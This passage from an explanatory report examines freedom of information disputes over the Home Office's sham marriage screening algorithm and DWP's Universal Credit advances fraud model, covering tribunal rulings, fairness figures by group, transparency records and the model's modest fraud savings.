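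For now MPs have to ask one department at a time. On 18 November 2026, Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked DWP whether it used any open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from a developer based in China. Eight days later DWP replied that it did not (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). Other departments may find such questions harder to answer. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the Ministry of Defence has no central record of when staff use AI to help write policy and leaves them to check the results themselves.

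A list of models would be much less useful to a benefit claimant. She might learn from it that DWP had a licence for a particular model, but not whether the department used it to answer emails or to pick out claims for investigation. For that she would need a record of the tool, with its purpose, its role in the decision and how to appeal. The two lists may also end up in different departments, since GDS is not moving to the Cabinet Office when the government breaks up DSIT.

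## Two disputes over disclosure: the sham marriage tool and the benefit fraud model

The Public Law Project could not find out how two government tools worked, although departments had confirmed using them. The Home Office has software that picks out engaged couples for sham marriage investigations, and DWP has a model that scores requests for early Universal Credit payments by their risk of fraud. Both departments withheld important details under section 31, the FOI exemption for crime prevention and immigration control.

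### How the Home Office sorts couples

A sham marriage is one that a couple without a genuine relationship enters to get around immigration controls. When a couple gives notice of marriage, the registrar must refer them to the Home Office if either partner is a foreign national who has limited or no immigration status or can't show that they are exempt. In England and Wales, the registrar sends the couple's details electronically, along with a report if the couple seemed suspicious. An algorithm has rated these couples red or green since at least April 2019, according to the Public Law Project (2021). Staff sort referrals from Scotland and Northern Ireland by hand, using the same risk factors.

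A green rating, or "pass", lets the couple marry after the usual 28 days. After a red rating, or "fail", the Home Office can extend the wait to 70 days while officers interview the couple and ask for documents. A couple who don't cooperate and have no reasonable excuse can't marry on that notice, though they may give notice again. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) reported that a red rating can also put someone's immigration status at risk and lead to deportation.

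The tool uses eight criteria, which the Home Office chose in 2018–19 while training the model. Three are public: the registrar's observations of the couple's behaviour, the number of journeys they have made together and their age difference. The model combines all eight, so a high value for one doesn't determine the result. These details come from the Home Office's equality impact assessment, which the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024) quotes at length.

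The Home Office says that nationality is not one of the tool's eight criteria, but a graph in the assessment shows that 20% to 25% of couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed. The rate was about 15% for couples with a Pakistani partner and 10% for those with an Indian partner, according to evidence in the First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023). The Greek and Bulgarian rates are less certain because they are based on fewer than 500 marriages.

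Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford who gave evidence for the charity, described several ways this could happen without a nationality field. The Home Office trained the model on the results of past investigations. If officers had investigated some nationalities more closely, they would have found more shams among them, and the model would have learned that pattern. A wide age gap might also be a reliable sign of a sham in most communities but not in those where such gaps are normal. Or sham marriages might in fact be more common among some nationalities.

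Results for each nationality would help distinguish these explanations, but openDemocracy obtained only the overall figures. Of roughly 107,000 referrals, officials extended the wait in 15,000 cases and found 1,319 shams. Even if every sham was among the extended cases, shams made up only about 9% of them. The figures include years before the algorithm, so they don't directly measure its accuracy, but they suggest that the system delays many genuine weddings.

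### The request for the criteria

On 27 November 2020, the charity asked for the tool's impact assessments and internal guidance. Three weeks later the Home Office confirmed that it used the tool and sent documents with the list of criteria blacked out. An internal review upheld the redaction in June 2021. The charity complained to the Information Commissioner, who ruled for the Home Office in July 2022.

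That September the Home Office agreed to release two criteria, shared travel and age difference, but kept five others secret. The concession was small, as the charity had already pointed out that other parts of the same document mentioned some of the criteria. An official told the Commissioner that the age criterion might cause some indirect discrimination, and that the public interest in understanding the justification outweighed the risk of disclosure.

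The Home Office's main argument for withholding the criteria was that couples could use them to get a pass. It said organised criminals, who make money from sham marriages and coerce vulnerable people into them, could also sell advice on how to do so.

Joe Tomlinson, a professor of public law at York and formerly the charity's research director, replied that the Home Office should assess each criterion separately. Some traits are fixed, and changing others may take a lot of money or effort. The charity wasn't asking how much weight each criterion carried, so a couple couldn't know whether faking one would help. The Home Office had also already released criteria that people could game, such as shared travel.

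Binns explained that critics could use the list of inputs alone to check whether the tool relied on a protected characteristic or on something inextricably linked to one. Figures for each group can show that a tool affects people unequally, but the inputs help critics work out why, and whether the department could have used a fairer criterion.

Tomlinson's argument is strong for fixed traits but weaker for anything a couple can stage or lie about. Outsiders can't judge how well it applies to the five secret criteria, because they don't know which of them are fixed traits. Both tribunals saw the list in private, but neither published a separate assessment of each criterion.

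### Why the charity lost

The First-tier Tribunal dismissed the charity's appeal on 1 February 2023. The tribunal considered it "predictable" that people would adapt their behaviour or answers if the criteria were released. It accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but doubted that releasing the criteria would help anyone understand that discrimination, because the referral of couples to the tool could be discriminatory too.

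This is a poor reason for secrecy, because if bias can enter at two stages, anyone investigating it needs information about both. The finding of discrimination is also limited, because the Home Office was not a party to the case and indirect discrimination is lawful if a department can justify it.

The charity appealed to the Upper Tribunal, where it had to show an error of law. Judge Zachary Citron therefore had to decide only whether the lower tribunal had been entitled to withhold the criteria, not whether he would have released them himself. The case law required "a very significant and weighty chance" of real harm. In his ruling of 28 February 2024, he held that the tribunal could infer such a chance from the circumstances, without examples of anyone gaming a similar system. The scheme targeted dishonest people, some of them in organised crime, and such people would predictably use whatever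 they learned to avoid detection.

Citron gave the professors' evidence limited weight because they hadn't seen the secret criteria and weren't experts on sham marriages. They had also said less about people who lie, or about gangs who choose couples likely to pass. He accepted that "more, or better, evidence" might have been available, but held that this didn't make the decision irrational.

The ruling is weak evidence that gaming would happen, because the Upper Tribunal was reviewing someone else's prediction. It is more important as a guide to section 31, under which a department can win with a plausible account of how dishonest people would use the information, even if it can't show that anyone has done so.

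The charity had also asked for the figures behind the nationality graph, which might have been more informative than the criteria. The Home Office replied that no further review existed. The Commissioner forgot to rule on this part of the complaint and later apologised. Citron held that the tribunals had no power to decide it because the Commissioner's notice didn't mention it. The First-tier Tribunal had thought the charity might well be right about the underlying material.

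### The threatened court case and the missing record

The First-tier Tribunal had suggested judicial review as another way to deal with discrimination. On 16 February 2023, the Public Law Project wrote to the Home Office threatening to seek one. It argued that the tool indirectly discriminated by nationality, that the Home Office had neglected its equality duty, and that the secrecy broke data protection rules. It also suspected that some couples faced investigation without any official reviewing the "fail", which would mean that ministers had unlawfully left the decision to a machine. The Home Office declined to discuss the specifics with the BBC (*Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*). The charity doesn't appear to have announced a claim, a settlement or a withdrawal since, so the courts have probably never ruled on whether the tool is lawful.

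The Home Office still uses the sham marriage tool. Guidance from December 2021 said that the notice period for a couple who failed the tool's check "will be extended". The November 2025 version (Home Office, 2025) says that it "may be extended", after "additional scrutiny from a decision maker". As written, this deals with the complaint about manual review, although the guidance doesn't explain the change.

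The tool doesn't appear to have an ATRS record, though it seems to need one because it sorts cases for officials and can delay a wedding by six weeks. The Home Office already confirmed the tool's existence in December 2020, so it could publish a record and leave out the five withheld criteria.

### The fraud model and the first fairness analysis

DWP has published much more about its model. A new Universal Credit claimant who needs money before the first payment can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the amount of that payment. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims for advances over roughly 18 months. DWP introduced the model in 2021. It is trained on the results of past advance requests and estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent.

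When the model rates a request as high risk, a member of staff reviews it and decides whether to pay. Staff don't see the rating and don't know that the model sent them the case. They also receive some control cases that the model did not rate as high risk. DWP's main defence against charges of bias is that a person always makes the decision.

At first the department published only its conclusion that a fairness analysis had raised no immediate concerns. According to the Public Law Project, the department withheld the results because of worries about fraudsters. The charity then obtained the 11-page analysis, dated February 2024, through a freedom of information request. The analysis compared how often the model flagged different groups and what happened to the cases it flagged. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that both comparisons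 showed statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

DWP had redacted the most useful details, so readers couldn't tell which age groups or nationalities fared worse, or whether the model flagged disabled people more or less often than others. The department hadn't tested for differences by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. The analysis also didn't discuss automation bias. Hiding the score from staff should reduce that risk, but they may still treat a case more suspiciously because it was referred to them for a fraud check.

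### The figures published in July 2025

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published on 17 July, finally gave the figures, which cover requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, DWP divided the share of requests that the model flagged by the share for a comparison group. It did the same with the share of flagged requests that staff refused, counting each refusal as a correct flag. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and DWP calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

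| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
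| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The most striking figure, 49.24 for people over 65, matters least because they can rarely claim Universal Credit and made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying because the model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were correct little more than half as often. DWP admitted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for the older groups and promised to retrain it.

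The nationality result is harder to judge. Flags were about equally accurate for UK and non-UK nationals, so the model doesn't seem to have flagged non-UK nationals on weaker grounds. But it flagged them more than twice as often, so the share of requests that it flagged and staff then approved was also more than twice as high for them. DWP says nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality.

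DWP described the result for couples as "good" because the model flagged couples less often than single people and its flags on them were also less often correct. This test is based only on whether each rate was higher or lower for couples, not on the size of the difference. The model flagged couples almost as often as single people, yet a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct.

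Age was the only protected characteristic that DWP measured. The department relies on optional equality questions for the others, and fewer than 70% of flagged claimants had given usable answers. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP might have created systems that were "untestable for discrimination".

The assessment also undermined the case for the earlier redactions. A fraudster inventing a claimant could learn from it that the model is less likely to flag someone who reports an illness. DWP had withheld this kind of detail to prevent gaming, then published it a few months after the FOI release became public.

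### How much fraud the model catches

DWP's most senior official, Sir Peter Schofield, told the Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that staff had refused around 7,000 of the requests it flagged, or about 2,300 correct flags a year. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, so the correct flags amount to roughly 0.16% of that number. The percentage would be a little higher if it were based only on the requests the model scored, which Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, puts at almost a million a year.

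The figure doesn't settle whether the tool is proportionate, because even an excellent model would catch few cases if fraud were very rare. In Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), Schofield says that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme and can't give the exact proportion of requests that are fraudulent. But DWP asks staff to check a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, so it should have a rough idea of what the model misses.

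A fair judgement would also depend on how many honest people the model flags and what happens to them. DWP reports that a flagged request was 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as one in its random sample. This is better than checking at random, but could still produce many false alarms. If 1% of requests were fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 flags would be wrong. DWP's highest estimate of fraud and error in advances is £60 million out of £0.8 billion, or 7.5% of the money. If a similar share of requests were fraudulent, nearly four in five flags would still be wrong.

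DWP puts the median delay at one day for people whose requests staff approve. That is short, though it could matter to someone with no money for food, and the median doesn't measure the longest waits. But the alternative DWP used before, requiring a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance, was slower for everyone.

The financial case looks weaker. The savings come to at most about £1.7 million a year, and DWP didn't answer when the trade publication PublicTechnology asked whether they exceeded the cost of the model. In its fairness assessment, DWP said the model had contributed to a fall of more than half in this type of fraud, but Schofield attributed much more of the prevention to the department's wider controls. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project reasonably said the figures raised questions about proportionality, since DWP had justified the tool partly by its effectiveness.

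### What the public record adds

DWP published the model's ATRS record on 16 December 2025, more than four years after the standard was launched and five months after the fairness assessment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* states what the model is for, which team owns it, that no outside company was involved and that staff make the final decision. It also explains that claimants can appeal against a refusal in the usual way. This basic information is useful, but most of it was already public.

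DWP withheld 17 fields under section 31, including the scale of use, the design of the system, nearly everything about the training data, and the model's name and version. The record describes the inputs only as "features using claim characteristics", so a claimant can't find out which facts about her raised her score. Nor can she find out how many other people the model flags. The section on risks lists no risks and repeats DWP's view that there is little cause for concern.

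The record links to the July 2025 assessment for discrimination and adds no figures of its own. The FOI release had shown that differences existed before DWP was willing to publish their size. Outsiders can't appeal against the blank fields in the record, and Selman warned that departments risk "marking their own homework".

In July 2025 Big Brother Watch published *Suspicion by Design*, a report based partly on internal documents about the Advances model and several pilot tools. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the group complains that DWP now withholds details it used to disclose, including coding languages, and went to court to keep the model's data risks secret. The group calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias", which goes further than the evidence, because a difference between groups may reflect real differences in fraud. Its demand that DWP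 stop using any tool with bias it can't explain is more careful, and DWP's own figures for older claimants make it reasonable.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reached a more favourable conclusion after visiting DWP and seeing restricted data. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), published on 6 August, accepts that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. The claim about risk factors is credible, since the IMA saw material that the public can't. But unless EU citizens fare much better than other foreign nationals, the claim about disadvantage is hard to reconcile with DWP's finding that the model flags non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. DWP hasn't published separate figures for EU citizens.

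By April 2026, DWP had still not published the results of the promised retraining. Trendall then expected them to appear later that year in an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, concerns that assessment. The Public Accounts Committee published the letter on 3 September.

The department is testing another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). It again says that staff will make every decision. These Targeted Case Reviews require claimants to send in evidence, and DWP expects to carry out more than two million by the end of the decade. Pilots need ATRS records too, so DWP shouldn't wait until the model is in full use to publish one.
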